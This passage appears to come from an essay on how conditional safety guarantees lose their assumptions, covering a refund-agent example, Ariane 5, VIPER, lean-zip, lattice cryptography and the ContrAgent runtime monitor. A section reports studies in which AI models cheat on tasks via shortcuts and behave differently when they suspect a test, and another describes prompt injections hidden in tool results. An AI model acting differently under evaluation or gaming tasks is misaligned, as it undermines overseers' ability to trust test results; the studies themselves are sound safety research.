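- New knowledge weakens the assumption. A mathematician publishes a way to forge the signatures by which the bank recognises the gate's payments.

Changed inputs, reuse and updates can make a true assumption false. New knowledge doesn't change the system, but it can reveal that an assumption was already false, as when people discover that signatures they relied on could always be forged.

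### When the inputs change

A classifier can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Gupta and Joshi's review included a verifier that accepted far more wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. That result came from comparing sets of answers, not from tracking a deployed system over time, but the shop could see the same effect if its customers switched to a better writing tool.

The shop can easily track the length of messages, the number of photographs and the spread of the classifier's scores. A sudden shift in these is a reason to look closer, but the panel has to judge a random sample of recent refunds to find out whether errors have risen.

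Suppose the panel rechecks 300 paid refunds each quarter and raises an alarm if it finds three or more unauthorised ones. With the error rates calculated earlier, 0.12% of paid refunds are unauthorised, and the alarm goes off by chance in about 0.6% of quarters. If the share rises to 1.8% because the trained agent now writes the claims, the alarm goes off in about 91% of quarters. By the time it does, the shop may have paid about 40 unauthorised refunds.

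### Behaviour in tests and in use

An AI agent's inputs change at the moment of release if it can tell a test from real work. Developers who rely on test results assume, at least roughly, that

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{test}) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{use})$$

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript of a behavioural audit. The judge scored 43% of transcripts as cases where the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

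*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such a change, using a task on which the models sometimes cheat by taking a shortcut. Telling the models, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and both versions of the task were tests, so neither rate comes from real use. But if a developer measured 7% in a labelled test and the rate in use was 34%, they would see almost five times as many failures as expected.

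*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable production situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The right purpose and the wrong one moved its success rate in opposite directions. The two experiments may agree more than they seem to, because peralice's added sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured.

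Since the gap can go in either direction, the shop cannot correct for it by adding a safety margin to its test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. The gap does not affect the theorem about the gate, which assumes nothing about the agent, but it could affect the 16% false acceptance rate, which came from claims the agent wrote during an audit. The panel's quarterly sample is also unaffected as long as the agent cannot tell which refunds the panel will check.

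### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 37 seconds after the start of its main engine sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software that had worked on Ariane 4.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement and orientation. It converted an internal value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that limit, the conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down. An identical backup unit had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

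Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

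Nobody rechecked the assumption, for several reasons:

- The source code gave no justification for leaving the variables unprotected, so outside reviewers could easily miss the decision.
- The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore never tested the unit on that trajectory.
- In 1992 the project decided to replace the real units with simulated ones in tests of the whole flight, partly because the units counted as fully qualified.

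The faulty calculation had no purpose in flight. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The project kept it for commonality, and the board presumed this was because people were reluctant to change software that worked.

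The board concluded that ground tests with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. With such a declaration, someone could have compared the device's limits with the new trajectory.

### Passing assumptions to the integrator

Chip makers often design a part before knowing which vehicle will contain it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The developer has to assume what the vehicle will require of the part and what the rest of the vehicle will provide, and must pass these assumptions on with the part. For example, a chip's safety analysis might assume that a separate circuit cuts the power if the voltage rises too high.

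The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must then confirm each assumption for that vehicle. If the vehicle has no such circuit, the integrator can add one, have the part changed, or show that its absence does not matter. The developer's analysis does not cover the vehicle until one of these is done.

The refund classifier could come with the scope limits from the shop's contract and a note that "damage" means what the clothing staff understand by it. The furniture department would find that its use of the classifier fails at least the condition about "damage". The rule only works if somebody compares the stated conditions with the new use. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board asked for outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments, not just check that verifications had been done.

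### When someone updates the trusted base

An update can break an assumption even if every interface stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) gave customer-service agents a set of rules in their prompts. The agents handled 94% of forbidden requests safely when they ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 45% when they ran on the smaller Flash-Lite with the same rules.

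The shop can record a digital fingerprint of the tested classifier and have the gate stop if the fingerprint changes. If the classifier runs on a supplier's computers, the shop needs a contractual promise that the version will stay fixed, and should still resubmit a few hundred old requests each week to check whether the answers have changed. It cannot refuse all updates, because some, like the July patches to Lean, repair the trusted base. After each update, the shop needs to re-audit whatever depended on the old version.

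### The lattice results of November 2026

Much of cryptography consists of conditional guarantees. A proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem, and cryptographers assume that nobody can solve that problem in a reasonable time. The evidence for the assumption is mostly that many experts have tried to solve the problem and failed.

Two standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely for their security on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM sets up encryption keys and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, and both should withstand quantum computers. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit.

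On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by a Claude model, that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is roughly

$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component, $k$ is the number of components, and $\text{poly}(k)$ is a polynomial in $k$.

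Larger components add much less security than cryptographers had believed. If $k$ is fixed and the attack takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the attacker's work from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$ steps. For an attack that takes $2^n$ steps, it would rise from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

The real exponents are far bigger than those in this example. The new attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it is much slower than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also gain security by increasing $k$ while keeping $n$ at 256, whereas the attack's advantage appears as $n$ grows. But CIRG expects improvements soon, and nobody knows whether they will make the standards easier to break.

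Reactions differed mainly in which assumption people had in mind. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later comment that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the attack's dependence on $k$. Anthropic told reporters that its "long-term confidence" in two major standards had fallen. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, urged organisations to adopt them faster, and called for a fresh look at existing projections.

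These statements are compatible. The assumption that the problems get harder very quickly as $n$ grows is now false for quantum computers. The assumption that nobody can break ML-KEM at its present size still stands, but with less support than before. Anthropic's other papers strengthened the evidence for lattices without the extra structure, finding no better attack and some new theoretical support. By contrast, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened the signature scheme HAWK itself, though it affected no production system.

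If the gate signs its payments with ML-DSA, the shop's assumption about the payment route depends on this mathematics. Nothing in the shop's logs would have changed on 30 November, so a person has to follow the research. CIRG recommends systems whose owners can replace a scheme quickly, and hybrids of schemes built on different mathematics. If the bank required signatures from two such schemes on every payment, a forger would have to break both.

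### Monitoring assumptions with ContrAgent

Software can monitor some of the other assumptions while the system runs. Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which sits between an agent and its tools and checks each event against a library of contracts. ContrAgent separates what the agent controls, such as which tool it calls and for what amount, from what comes from its environment, such as tool results, user messages and permissions. Assumptions may refer only to the environment.

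In one of their examples, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. After each event, the contract has one of three values:

| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The assumption has failed for good. | The service returns an invalid authorisation. |
| Fail | The guarantee has failed for good, but the assumption has not. | The agent proposes a $50 refund when the valid limit is $42. |
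| Active | Neither has failed for good. | The agent proposes a $30 refund under the same limit. |

"For good" means nothing later in the session could repair the failure. If the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, the contract stays active while the confirmation is outstanding and fails only if the session ends without one.

An operator can use the distinction to decide whether to investigate the agent or the policy service. In either case, ContrAgent intervenes by blocking the call, redirecting it to a safer one, or referring it to a person, so the agent is not allowed to carry on after an assumption fails. ContrAgent can also withhold a bad tool result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

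Reviews of finished sessions need more care, because an assumption that fails at any point makes the contract idle for the whole session. If the agent overpaid at noon and the policy service broke down at one o'clock, the final verdict would not count the overpayment against the agent, even though a live monitor would have blocked it at noon.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on 280 customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model.

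| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With Flash-Lite, ContrAgent's safety figure stayed at 98%, although the agent completed fewer permitted tasks. But the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover. In recordings of attacks that hide instructions in emails and other tool results, ContrAgent would have cut the attacks' success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only changed what the agent wrote to the user.

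These tests measure how well ContrAgent enforces guarantees but not how often it correctly recognises a failed assumption, so there is much less evidence for that part of the design.

ContrAgent also depends on the software that reports events to it, and it cannot judge the meaning of free text. In the shop, it could detect that a return record is missing, that a request has six photographs, or that the agent lacks a permission. The shop still needs the warehouse's stock count to catch a record of a return that never happened, and the panel to catch a doctored photograph that the classifier has accepted.

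### Responding to a failed assumption

The right response depends on whether the system can safely stop. The gate can, because a customer who waits a day for a refund suffers little harm, but a rocket in flight cannot. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board judged that shutting down the processor "finally proved fatal", and recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data.

After the shutdown, the unit also sent diagnostic data that the main computer processed as flight data and used to steer. A component therefore has to report a failure in a form that the receiver cannot process as a normal answer. If the shop's record service returned 0 whenever it could not find an order, the gate would treat the customer as having received no earlier refunds.

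The shop could decide on its responses before release:

| Sign of failure | Immediate response | Before normal service resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The order records disagree with the warehouse's. | Send affected returns to staff. | Correct the records and recheck recent refunds. |
| A payment has no matching acceptance. | Freeze the refund account. | Find and close the other payment route. |
| A program differs from its approved copy. | Stop all payments. | Restore the old version or audit the new one. |
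| A request falls outside the agreed scope. | Send that request to staff. | Nothing, if the gate caught it before the classifier saw it. |
| The panel finds three unauthorised refunds in its sample. | Send all damage claims to staff. | Repeat the audit on current claims. |
| Researchers publish a practical attack on the signature scheme. | Require a second, unrelated signature. | Replace the scheme. |

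An assumption can fail some time before an alarm goes off, so the shop should treat the guarantee as unsupported from the last check that the assumption passed, and review the refunds paid since then. The daily limit of £2,000 caps the loss in the meantime. If the classifier failed completely just after a quarterly check, the shop could lose up to about £180,000 before the next one, compared with about £14,000 if the panel checked every week. Neither figure holds if money can leave by a route that bypasses the gate, which is why an unmatched payment should freeze the whole account.

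## How readers lose the conditions

The shop can only watch an assumption that somebody remembers. Most people who rely on a guarantee never read the theorem. They read an abstract, a headline or a sales page, each shorter than the one before. Suppose the engineer's full statement is this:

> If the order records are accurate, version 3 of the refund agent pays less than 1% of unauthorised requests on orders under £500.

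The conditions could disappear one at a time:

| Where | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Version 3 of the refund agent pays less than 1% of unauthorised requests on orders under £500. | The assumption about the records |
| Title | Version 3 of the refund agent pays less than 1% of unauthorised requests. | The scope |
| Press report | Version 3 of the refund agent never pays an unauthorised request. | The probability |
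| Buyer | The refund agent never pays an unauthorised request. | The version |

The conditions can be lost without anyone in this chain lying, and most of the changes look like ordinary shortening. But the buyer may now run version 4 on £2,000 orders, with records that nobody has checked.

### What Cohn proved about VIPER

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. The design was deliberately simple, and the chip stopped if it detected an error. Its designers, John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw, wanted a proof that the circuits met the specification. A direct proof was not feasible at the time, so the designers planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions of the chip,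 as the sociologist MacKenzie (1996) explains in *Knowing Machines*.

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Top level | How each instruction changes the memory and the registers that a programmer can see |
| Major-state machine | The phases of an instruction, such as fetching it and reading from memory |
| Block model | The main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and their connections |
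| Gate level | The logic gates that the manufacturer puts on the chip |

Cullyer spent three weeks on a pencil-and-paper proof that the major-state machine matched the top level. RSRE then hired the University of Cambridge, where Avra Cohn produced a machine-checked version. Her proof took six months and more than a million steps, and it exposed errors in the major-state description that invalidated Cullyer's proof. For example, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents.

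This first link was the only one anyone completed, and it covers surprisingly little. Both descriptions represent the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so Cohn could prove that they matched without checking the arithmetic. They would still have matched if that expression had given the wrong answer for 2 + 2.

Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the block model. It took her more than seven million steps to work out what the block model does for every type of instruction. She had to assume that the machine started in a reasonable state, that nobody reset it during an instruction and that the memory always answered in time. She did not prove that the results agreed with the top level. She wrote that some of the arithmetic results were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

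For the last link, from the block model to the gates, RSRE used a kind of simulation called intelligent exhaustion, which takes advantage of inputs that don't affect the output. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, so one test with the other input left unspecified covers two cases. If the tests cover every case, they amount to a proof. RSRE ran more than 6,000 test patterns, but nobody proved that these covered every case. The arithmetic unit was too large for the method, so the team tested it in 4-bit pieces and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the pieces worked together.

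### How people sold VIPER

VIPER went on sale while this work was still under way. The designers' main paper opened with the claim that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs met the top-level specification. According to MacKenzie, the paper later made clear that part of the chain was unfinished. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have missed this.

The claim then became stronger as others repeated it. Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it failsafe. These phrases all omit the level of description, the reset and the possibility that the memory might not respond.

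Cohn had become worried about this language, and in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) she argued, much as Fetzer had about programs, that a proof can cover only formal descriptions, not a physical chip or a designer's intentions. Those descriptions can be wrong. In her first description of the block model, she had swapped the names of two lines, and she noticed the mistake only by chance, after deriving plausible results from it.

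She did not want people to stop using the word "verified", but she wanted them to say three things whenever they used it:

- which features of the device the specification leaves out
- how close to the hardware the descriptions come
- which starting states and normal conditions the proof assumes

By her rules, VIPER was verified "at the major state level", which was not enough to usefully call it simply "verified". She also explained that the formal theorem states its assumptions openly, as the "if" part of an implication, but people easily overlook them when they write advertisements and other informal summaries.

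### The review for NASA

NASA commissioned an independent review of VIPER from the company Computational Logic. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", though they accepted that engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally.

Besides the missing links, they found gaps in the formal specification. It left out several of VIPER's safety features, including the rule that the chip stops if the memory fails to respond. It also defined addition only as an operation on strings of bits, and nobody had shown that this operation adds numbers correctly. The informal description said that the processor would stop if a sum was too large to store, but the formal specification never mentioned signed numbers. A programmer could not have used the formal specification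 to prove that a program adds two integers, even if no links had been missing.

MacKenzie points out that Computational Logic was developing a verified processor and could be seen as a rival. But Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft of the review, and Kershaw acknowledged in a foreword that the proof was incomplete. Kershaw added that RSRE had since replaced intelligent exhaustion with a better method and used it to confirm most of a later chip, VIPER 1A. Anyone who quotes the review therefore needs to say which version of VIPER and which check they mean.

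### How the legal dispute ended

The buyers learned of these problems late. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article about Teknis, an Australian company that was building a railway signalling system around VIPER. Eighteen months into the work, Teknis threatened to sue for misrepresentation. Charter complained that it had not seen Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until mid-1989. Marconi, which made the chips, had asked the ministry for a meeting about what anyone could guarantee, but the ministry cancelled it.

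In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging that it had negligently misrepresented both the chip and its market. The ministry denied this. According to a newspaper report reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry also required Charter to put up £75,000 to cover the ministry's legal costs if Charter lost. Charter stopped trading on 2 May, dropped the case and went into liquidation. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) cites a message of 5 June titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn". The case never reached a hearing, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

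The ministry defended the VIPER chip in a statement of 23 May, printed in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1991). It said there was "debate among theoreticians" about the proof, but that nobody had found an error in the design. MacKenzie agrees that nobody had found a bug in the chips. The ministry also said it was not using VIPER in any of its own safety-critical systems.

The inflated claim was probably not the only reason VIPER failed. The processor was also slow, and many engineers preferred familiar ones whose bugs they already knew. VIPER's defenders could reply that mathematicians rarely write out fully formal proofs. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof from rigorous argument, and some people would call either one a proof. But the advertisements went too far even if a rigorous argument counts as a proof, because nobody had finished comparing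 the arithmetic at the two levels by any method.

### The lean-zip theorem

A more recent case shows readers making the opposite mistake as well. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, into Lean. The result is called lean-zip. The model also proved a theorem about it. If $|x|$ is the size of the data $x$ in bytes, then for every compression level $\ell$

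$$|x| < 2^{30} \Rightarrow \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, \ell)) = x$$

In other words, if someone compresses less than 1 gigabyte of data and then decompresses it, they get the same data back.

In *Lean*, the slides for a talk on 30 March, Lean's creator de Moura (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This leaves out the size limit. His slides from May were more exact because they showed the whole theorem and called the property "round-trip correctness". In June, slides from Lean's developers showed a new version in which the caller chooses the maximum size. A reader therefore needs to know the version of the theorem as well as the version of the program.

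The theorem is also weaker than the word "correct" suggests. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, but a real decompression program also has to open files from unknown sources.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), the essay that introduced lean-zip to the public, makes the broader claim that when every component has a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". In a discussion of the essay opened by a user called regulator, one reader called this a mistake. The reader had a point, since Abadi and Lamport's two processes, each waiting for the other to reach 1, both satisfy their contracts even though neither ever reaches 1.

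### Two bugs outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed lean-zip in April, running it on altered inputs as Cai and colleagues did with Keel. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification would not lead the AI agent running the test to give up. The agent, based on Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

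One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file can declare that it contains several exabytes (millions of terabytes) of data. The program tried to allocate that much memory without checking the declared size, and crashed. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part of the code.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$. But it calculates with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after $2^{64} - 1$. If a file claims the largest possible size, the result is

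$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program can write far past their end. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The archive reader was outside its scope, and the runtime belonged to the trusted base.

The post itself is inconsistent about what was verified. It describes the stripped-down code, including the ZIP handling, as purely verified, which would make any bug there a bug in verified code, but later reports that the archive reader had no theorems. It also credits verification for the absence of memory errors in the Lean code, but the theorem is about getting the same data back, not about memory. The absence of memory errors is probably due in large part to the Lean language, which prevents most of them even in code without proofs.

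### The argument over the title

Readers argued about the post's title in a thread that bumbledraven (2026) opened on the forum Hacker News, under the heading *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. Several called the title misleading because the proved part had no known bugs. Others went too far in the opposite direction and blamed the proof:

- One reader placed the bug in Lean's kernel, where it could have cast doubt on every theorem in Lean, but it was in the runtime.
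- Another argued that every proof ultimately depends on something unproved, and that this invalidates the whole chain. It only makes the conclusion conditional.
- A third cited Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. That result does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct.

The post's defenders reasonably pointed out that people run the whole tool, and someone whose server has just crashed doesn't care which file the theorem covered. But as one reader in the thread noticed, the title is wrong whether "this program" means the compression code, in which nobody found a bug, or the whole tool, which Lean never proved correct.

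Readers sometimes keep the conditions. Bowne and Spindler (2026) summarised the story in a news digest two days later and noted that both bugs were outside the verified code. The comments show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how common they are, because forum commenters are not a random sample.

### Research on readers

Psychologists have measured a related mistake, which is reading "if" as "if and only if". Many people who are told "If the classifier is right, the refund system is safe" also infer that the system is unsafe if the classifier is wrong. The linguists Geis and Zwicky described this habit in *On Invited Inferences* (1971), with the example "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars."

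In a typical experiment, participants read a rule such as "If there is an A, there is a 3", are then told that there is no A, and decide whether it follows that there is no 3. It doesn't follow, but participants accepted the inference roughly 55% of the time across the 65 experiments that Schroyens and Schaeken combined in 2003. Someone who reads a guarantee this way will treat a failed assumption as proof that the system is unsafe, although it may still be safe.

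*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared the claims in 462 press releases from British universities with those in the original papers and in 668 news stories.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
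|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was already in the universities' press releases. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. Journalists might have exaggerated the same exciting results anyway.

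Many people now read a language model's summary instead of the paper. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The typical error was to lose scope by turning a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general. Three of the models did this in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten are now out of date, so these rates may not apply to current models.

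The closest evidence concerns differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about databases. A method $M$ for publishing statistics has it if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

The number $\epsilon$ determines how strong the protection is. One person's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when $\epsilon = 0.1$, and at most about 148 times as likely when $\epsilon = 5$. A company could truthfully advertise differential privacy in either case.

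In *"I need a better description"* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people using descriptions of differential privacy based on ones published by companies and other organisations. The description people read affected the leaks they expected differential privacy to prevent, and these expectations could be wrong for the system in question. In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara and colleagues gave 963 people different explanations of the same kind of guarantee. People understood the risk better when the explanation gave the odds than when it left out $\epsilon$.

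None of these studies tested guarantees about AI safety. The privacy surveys are the most relevant, since they concern a proved guarantee whose strength depends on a number that people often leave out. The other three lines of research show that readers and writers drop conditions in logic puzzles, health news and scientific summaries. They seem likely to do the same with safety theorems, but nobody can apply these studies' percentages to the refund agent.

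### The dispute over "provably safe" AI

Some researchers think the phrase "provably safe" is itself misleading. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about AI "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about simplified models of it. Dickson's example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but nobody could prove that the lander would reach the ground safely. Dickson also accused supporters of guaranteed safe AI of promising 0% failure rates for complex systems in the physical world.

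*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about models but denies that this makes them useless. A model can be true without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees, not what the temperature is. The reply also denies that certainty and rough estimates are the only options, because engineers can prove a limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating.

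The reply is right on that second point. Dalrymple and colleagues had defined their guarantees to include limits of this kind, so Dickson's 0% left out a probability that was in the original proposal. But it is unsurprising that readers infer 0% from a programme name that includes "guaranteed safe".

The answer about models is weaker. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" is still an assumption about the world that a fire could make false. Engineers can choose a wider range, but must then prove the machine safe in more situations, which may be impossible. The reply suggests two further protections. A monitor could switch the system to a cautious backup when the data stop matching the model. Engineers could also prove safety for only a short period and require a new proof before the system continues. Both would reduce the harm from a bad model if the monitor detects the problem and the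 backup works.

Part of the disagreement was about scope. One supporter of provable safety answered Dickson that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design programs that are easy to verify. A sceptic accepted this for a program's own behaviour, but saw no way to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server, since nobody can list all the ways the rest of the world might break. The supporter then explained that the aim was to protect computers and cryptography from attacks by AI, which is much narrower than proving that an AI will always behave well. Another participant had taken the supporter's recent writing as a promise of the broader goal.

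A similar argument arose over an essay about a set of formal rules for self-driving cars. The essay originally claimed that if every car followed the rules, the cars would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic objected that roads can be slippery and that software can misread a road even when the sensors work. The essay's author changed the sentence to say that the cars would *cause* accidents only in that case, which is a much weaker claim. The critic had made a mistake too, saying that the rules ignored pedestrians, when they require a car to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away from one.

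In the same discussion, a researcher who believed that nobody can prove safety in an open world proposed renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions". Mathematicians use "modulo" to mean "apart from". The researcher also suggested measuring progress by how far people shrink the assumptions. The essay's author liked the idea and added the phrase to the title. Another reader agreed but thought the phrase was too clumsy to catch on and preferred "guarantee", which shops also use for their goods.

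The word "guarantee" can mislead readers, because a shop's guarantee is usually a promise to repair or replace something. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* pointed out, a promise to pay for a failure is not evidence that it won't happen. The longer phrase "provably safe modulo assumptions" is better because it tells readers that assumptions exist, but it does not tell them which ones. The refund agent would fit that description even if its classifier accepted every request. A shorter list of assumptions is not always better either. If the shop replaced its six assumptions with one, "everything works", readers would know less.

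### Questions to ask about a guarantee

No label can replace reading the conditions. Someone who has to rely on a guarantee can ask for them directly:

1. **What is the exact statement?** Ask for the theorem, or a full translation of it, instead of the abstract. The 1-gigabyte limit was visible in lean-zip's theorem but not in the slogan.
2. **What is the proof about?** It could concern a design, a program's code or a simplified model. For VIPER, the only complete proof related two abstract descriptions.
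3. **Is every step finished?** Ask which links people have proved, which they have only tested and which they still plan to do.
4. **What does the proof assume, and who has checked each assumption?** For the refund agent, the answer should name the person who compares the order records with the warehouse's.
5. **Which parts and inputs does it leave out?** In lean-zip, the answer included the code that reads files from strangers.
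6. **Could a useless or dangerous system satisfy the same statement?** A compressor that compresses nothing satisfies lean-zip's theorem, and a gate with a broken classifier satisfies the theorem about accepted refunds.
7. **Does it hold always, on average or with some probability?** If there is a probability, ask whether it applies to each use or to a whole year, and what data it came from.
8. **Which version does it cover?** Compare the program, the theorem and the oracle with the ones in use.
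9. **What happens if an assumption fails?** The shop could answer that it will lose at most £2,000 a day, as long as all payments go through the gate.
10. **If someone reports a failure, which part of the statement does it contradict?** It may contradict the theorem, one of the assumptions or neither. Only the first would mean that the proof was wrong.

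## Reporting a guarantee so that its conditions stay attached

A buyer should be able to find out when the refund agent's guarantee applies without asking ten questions. The engineer who writes the claim already knows most of the answers and can print them where the buyer will see them.

### Rules from contracts and proof-carrying code

Under a contract $(A, G)$, a component has to deliver the guarantee $G$ only when the assumptions $A$ hold. Reporting $G$ alone makes a stronger claim than the one that was proved, so the assumptions belong next to the guarantee, not in an appendix.

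The claim should also say who establishes each assumption. A buyer will want to know whether "the order records are accurate" is backed by a proof, a weekly stock count or nothing. Software can record this. *About Trust and Proof* (2024) describes a framework that stores which theorem prover reported proving a statement, and from what context, so that anyone who trusts that prover doesn't have to check the proof again.

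With proof-carrying code, the recipient sets the safety policy, and the sender attaches a proof that the program meets it. The refund agent's buyer has set no policy, so the seller should supply its own policy with the proof and a list of everything the buyer must still trust. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, a web page about proof checkers with their own correctness proofs, has such a list, which includes the reader's own computer.

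*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is an unusually good audit. It was published on 20 November 2026, the day the proof was announced, and lists each check with its result. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two other checks were still running and are listed as unfinished. The theorems also matched a separately published formal statement, but a person still has to read that statement to confirm that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

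The shop has no proof to send for its classifier, but it can send the test requests, the panel's verdicts and the classifier's answers so that a buyer can repeat the comparison. It should withhold some requests, because an agent trained on the published ones would do better on those than on new ones.

### seL4's page of assumptions

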